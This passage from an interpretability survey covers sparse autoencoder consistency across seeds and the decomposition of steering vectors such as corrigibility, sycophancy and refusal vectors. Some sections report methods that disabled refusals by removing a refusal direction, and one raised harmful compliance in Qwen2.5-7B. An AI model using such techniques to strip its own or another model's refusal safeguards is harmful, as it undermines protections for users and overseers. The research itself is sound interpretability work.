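*Archetypal SAE* (2025) keeps gradient descent but requires each entry to be a weighted average of real activations. This prevents entries from drifting outside the region the data occupy, which makes training more stable.

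### Methods that make seeds agree

Other researchers treat disagreement between seeds as a fault in training that better methods can correct. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that every SAE study should measure consistency. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched entries for well-configured TopK SAEs on language models. This average can't be compared directly with the 42% figure, which is the share of entries above a threshold.

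*Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at 1, which gives the two less freedom to diverge. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that recurred most often. After a little more training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE of the same size and contained few unstable latents.

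Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder, which has to estimate all the strengths in a single pass. On artificial data with 3,072 known features, they kept the entries of a trained ReLU SAE fixed and calculated the best strengths for each input separately. Explained variance rose from 0.66 to 0.89, so the entries were better than the encoder's results suggested. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For every activation, it solves for the strengths, recalculates the nonzero ones without the sparsity penalty, and then adjusts the entries. It also penalises similar entries that are active together.

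On the artificial data, ConSDL recovered nearly all the true features, even in settings where the other methods failed. On two image models and two small language models, the average cosine between matched entries from different seeds was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six SAE types but only 1.9% above the best of them. Agreement between the strengths was 13.3% above the best alternative. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues have not tried it on models with billions of parameters.

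Duplicate entries can also produce high agreement. For CLIP, a version of ConSDL without the last two steps reached an agreement of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the full method in the same setting, but 9,270 of the shortened version's 12,288 entries were duplicates. A consistency score should therefore come with a count of distinct entries.

Dictionaries that agree across seeds can still differ across sizes. In a small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP, one entry represented golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six corresponding entries, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever entry at both sizes. Absorption could also persist despite agreement between seeds, since two SAEs agree if both leave the "starts with S" latent off for "short".

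### Is there one right dictionary?

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model. With a complete list, but not a partial one, it might be possible to verify that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a list of the features the model truly uses. If a single correct list existed and SAEs were finding it, the overlap between separate runs should grow with dictionary size, but it shrinks.

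Disagreement between seeds may reflect how SAEs are trained rather than anything about the model. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to a training objective with many local optima. Choi and colleagues built artificial data with one correct list of entries, which ordinary SAEs often missed where a better method did not. Across those tests, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true entries (r = 0.90). Disagreement is therefore good evidence against treating any particular SAE as the correct list, but much weaker evidence that no correct list exists. The results on size are harder to attribute to training, because a better method can make two runs agree on "golden retriever" or on its parts but cannot establish which is the right unit.

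The pragmatic reply is that no single correct unit is needed. Leask and colleagues, in the stitching study, advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and the refusal results suggest doing the same with the training text. This works when researchers have an independent way to recognise a good latent. Kissane and colleagues could tell that the chat SAE was better because they already had the refusal direction from labelled requests. In such cases the labels may be enough on their own, since no SAE latent matched a simple linear classifier at identifying first letters.

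For concepts that nobody has labelled, it is useful to check whether a latent recurs across seeds, because one that appears in only one run may reflect how that run divided the space. Failing to find a latent is much weaker evidence about what the model represents. The web-text SAE had no clear latent for refusals, although the model refused harmful requests and its activations contained a refusal direction.

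## A steering vector read with the wrong dictionary

The refusal direction is an example of a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations, or subtract from them, to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they show the behaviour, subtract the activations of each pair, and average the differences:

v = average over all questions x of [h(x, y₊) − h(x, y₋)]

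Here y₊ is an answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is one that does not, and h is the activation at the answer.

A steering vector has the same dimension as an activation, so one can feed it to an SAE trained on activations and see which latents activate. This decomposition would be useful because steering vectors often contain unintended components. In an early study of GPT-2 XL (*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*), Conmy and Nanda improved a vector for talking about weddings by removing two directions that represented blank spaces, which came from padding the prompts to equal length. But the latents found this way often seemed irrelevant, and vectors rebuilt from them often steered worse than the originals. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) traced these failures to two mismatches between steering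 vectors and the SAEs used to interpret them.

### The same latents for a vector of zeros

Their main example is corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected or changed. One question tells the model that it will be less helpful to users who don't pay, and asks whether it consents. The team appended "(A)" or "(B)" to each question and computed the steering vector at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, where steering worked best. They then fed the vector to a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. As a check, they also fed the SAE a vector made entirely of zeros, which contains nothing to decompose. These are the strongest latents for each:

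| Latent | Corrigibility vector | All-zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The resemblance comes from the SAE's encoder, which computes the strengths as ReLU(W_enc v + b_enc), apart from a small threshold that this SAE adds. When v is zero, only the bias b_enc remains, so the right-hand column shows the biases of these latents. The corrigibility vector contributes only 5.98 of the 95.04 for latent 4888 and 0.40 of the 36.34 for latent 15603.

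Mayne and colleagues conclude that the decomposition reflects only the bias. That is slightly too strong, because latent 12695 is not among the top five latents for the zero vector. Its strength for the zero vector must therefore be below 10.74, so more than half of its strength of 22.64 in the steering vector's decomposition comes from the steering vector. Subtracting the zero vector's decomposition would have moved this latent to the top of the list.

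The team repeated the check with steering vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Latents 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second every time. For hallucination, latent 4888 had a strength of 81.73, which is lower than its strength for the zero vector. The hallucination vector therefore lowers this latent's strength, but someone reading the list would think the latent was the vector's largest component.

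### Why a longer vector doesn't help

The bias outweighs steering vectors because they are much shorter than ordinary activations. Scaling the vector up to a normal length doesn't solve the problem, because the bias is there to cancel a component of ordinary activations that steering vectors lack.

All activations at a layer share a large component. For latent 4888, this component has a strongly negative inner product with the encoder vector, and the positive bias brings the total back to around zero. The activations for the positive and negative prompts both contain this component, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the bias with nothing to cancel.

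Suppose a latent has the encoder vector (1, 0) and a bias of 10, and the first number in every ordinary activation is about −10. The average activation is (−10, 3) on the positive prompts and (−10, 1) on the negative ones. The latent is inactive on both, since −10 + 10 = 0. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, (0, 2), and it activates the latent with a strength of 0 + 10 = 10. Stretching the vector to (0, 20) leaves the strength at 10, because the first number is still zero. For the real latent 4888, a corrigibility vector ten times as long would raise the strength from 95 to about 149.

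Scaling up the steering vector enough would make the bias negligible, but it would also make negligible the negative biases and thresholds that keep irrelevant latents inactive. Every latent whose encoder vector had even a slightly positive inner product with the steering vector would then become active, possibly thousands of them.

The hub vectors in LatentLens arose from the same kind of shared component, and the remedy was to subtract it. But an SAE's encoder learned its biases with that component present, so subtracting it makes the input unlike anything the encoder was trained on.

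### Negative amounts

An SAE's latent strengths cannot be negative, but subtracting one from another can give a negative number. If a latent has a strength of 1 on the positive prompts and 5 on the negative ones, the steering vector contains −4 of that latent, which the SAE cannot express.

Of the latents active on positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest differences were also more active on the negative prompts. A share near one half is unsurprising, since swapping the two sets of prompts would reverse the sign of every difference. A decomposition without negative coefficients therefore omits many of the differences between the prompts, but these figures don't measure how much those differences contribute to steering.

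A negative amount of one latent can also make the wrong latent active. Latent 14004 activates strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so its true amount in the steering vector is negative, but the SAE returns 0.00. Latent 3517 rarely activates on either kind of prompt, yet it activates on the steering vector because it points in nearly the opposite direction to latent 14004 (their cosine is −0.82).

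Two arrows at that angle reproduce the error. Let latent 14004 be (1, 0) and latent 3517 be (−0.82, 0.57), and let the steering vector be (−1, 0), which is exactly −1 times latent 14004. Leaving out the biases, and using the same arrows for encoding and decoding, we get:

| Latent | True amount | Inner product with the vector | Strength in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14004 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3517 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

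The vector was made by removing the concept of latent 14004, but a reader would conclude that it adds the concept of latent 3517. The rebuilt vector, 0.82 times latent 3517, also leaves out about a third of the original's squared length.

Mayne and colleagues add that both descriptions may sometimes be right. If the model's activation is (3, 0), adding the steering vector gives (2, 0), which weakens latent 14004. If the activation is (0, 0), the result is (−1, 0), which can activate latent 3517. The vector's effect may therefore depend on the activation it is added to.

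### Encoding the prompts before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the activations for the positive and negative prompts separately, then subtracting the average strengths. Each activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e, so the steering vector becomes

v = W_dec (z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

where the bars denote averages. This solves both problems. The encoder receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction comes afterwards, so amounts can be negative. The disadvantage is that the result includes the SAE's errors on both sets of prompts. Mayne and colleagues left testing this method to future work, but others had already tried versions of it.

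The refusal study, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, used this method with its chat SAE. The three amounts furthest from zero were 1.55, 0.92 and −0.79, and the last belonged to a latent for harmless requests. Its negative sign makes sense because the refusal direction points away from harmless requests. An SAE applied directly to the vector could not have returned a negative amount.

Conmy and Nanda also found that latents with negative coefficients mattered. They had made their original steering vector by subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". A vector built from hand-picked, interpretable latents of the positive sentence steered much worse. They later built a version from the positive sentence's ten strongest latents, and subtracting the three or five strongest latents active only on the negative sentence drastically improved its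 steering. The first three seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and they could not explain why subtracting them helped so much.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, came to the opposite conclusion about steering. They encoded both sets of examples, subtracted one result from the other, and dropped latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens or respond most to the start of a text. For praise, the remaining latents included positive feedback (2.06), admiration (1.55), and scepticism and criticism (−2.09). The largest value was 3.13, for a latent described as sentence starters and transitional phrases.

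Keeping the negative latents often made steering worse, so the team used only one to eight positive ones. A language model then rated how well the output showed the intended behaviour and how coherent it was. The product of the two ratings, averaged over nine goals, was:

| Model | Mean difference | One SAE latent | SAE-targeted steering | Soo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.140 | 0.365 | 0.470 |
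| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.347 | 0.398 |

Soo and colleagues suggest that examples of a concept resemble one another, while examples without it can be about anything, so subtracting the latents of the examples without it may suppress language the model needs. The published comparison of different numbers of negative latents covers only two goals, with ten samples per setting. Leaving out the negative amounts also produces a different vector, which may steer better but doesn't describe what the mean difference contains, so interpreting an existing vector still requires them. Their method also adjusts the final vector using a separate model of how steering affects latents, so the scores don't isolate the benefit of encoding first.

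Encoding first has since become a common way to choose latents for steering. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compare latents on positive and negative examples. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline a version that keeps both the largest and the most negative differences.

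### Solving for the amounts directly

Another remedy keeps the SAE's dictionary but discards its encoder. A search procedure, such as the gradient pursuit used with the Jacobian lens, looks for a few entries d_j and amounts c_j that bring the sum of c_j d_j as close as possible to the steering vector. Without an encoder there is no encoder bias, so a vector of zeros gets amounts of zero. The problem with negative amounts remains unless the search allows them. In the example with two arrows, a search limited to positive amounts would still choose latent 3517, while one that allows both signs would find −1 times latent 14004.

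*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applied gradient pursuit to a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. It found two latents related to refusals, and removing the direction rebuilt from them stopped refusals more effectively than removing the original direction. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts with the SAE and then subtracting the results gave the same two latents. This agreement is reassuring because gradient pursuit doesn't use the encoder, though both methods depend on the same dictionary. The test used 100 samples, and the results were sensitive to the number of latents.

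Sycophancy was harder to reproduce with a few latents. In Phi-3, the three chosen latents had vaguer meanings and steered less effectively than the original vector. In Gemma, the researchers found no small combination that reproduced the steering. Even a correct search cannot make up for entries missing from the dictionary. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of vision-language models, uses this limit to measure how well an SAE covers a concept, by counting the entries needed to approximate the concept's steering vector.

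### Changing the dictionary

An SAE can also be designed to allow negative latent values. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values. One of its latents is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", where an ordinary SAE would need two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that splitting such a pair uses twice as many latents and breaks up a single concept.

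Zhu and colleagues compared how well steering methods make models refuse harmful requests, using two layers in each of two models. Their SAE scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than an ordinary TopK SAE and about the same as the mean difference. It lowered scores on general exam questions by about one point, compared with two to four for TopK.

Signed latents alone would not fix the reading of the corrigibility vector. The encoder would still add a bias, so a vector of zeros would return the latents with the largest biases, whether positive or negative. A negative value can also be ambiguous. In Bal's toy network, some pairs of separate features pointed in opposite directions, and a signed latent would treat them as two ends of one concept.

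Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead trained an SAE with only 16 latents on differences, each between an activation from a positive dataset and its nearest neighbour in a negative one. Differences are therefore the encoder's normal input. An entry's amount still cannot be negative, but the SAE can learn a separate entry for a direction that points away from a concept. To label an entry, the team steered the model with it and had a language model describe how the answers changed, so the labels refer to effects on the output.

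One of their steering vectors was the difference between unsafe and safe answers. In three of four settings, adding it made the model no more likely to comply with harmful requests. A possible explanation is that some of the SAE's entries made the model call a request illegal or withhold details. When the researchers removed one such direction from the vector, the harmful compliance score (on a scale of 0 to 1) rose from 0.057 to 0.352 at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The gains in the other three settings were much smaller, between 0.002 and 0.070.

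### Different vectors with the same effect

Even an exact decomposition describes only the vector, and different vectors can change a model in much the same way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors made by three methods, including the mean difference. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42, so an SAE could return different latents for each. But the connections through which the vectors affected the output overlapped by about 90% or more, and those identified for one vector also transmitted most of the effect of the others.

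Most of this effect does not depend on changing which tokens the model attends to. When the researchers froze all attention patterns at their unsteered values, steering performance fell by only 8.83%. They therefore calculated what the steering vector adds to the information that attention heads pass on. These contributions had recognisable meanings even when the steering vector itself did not.
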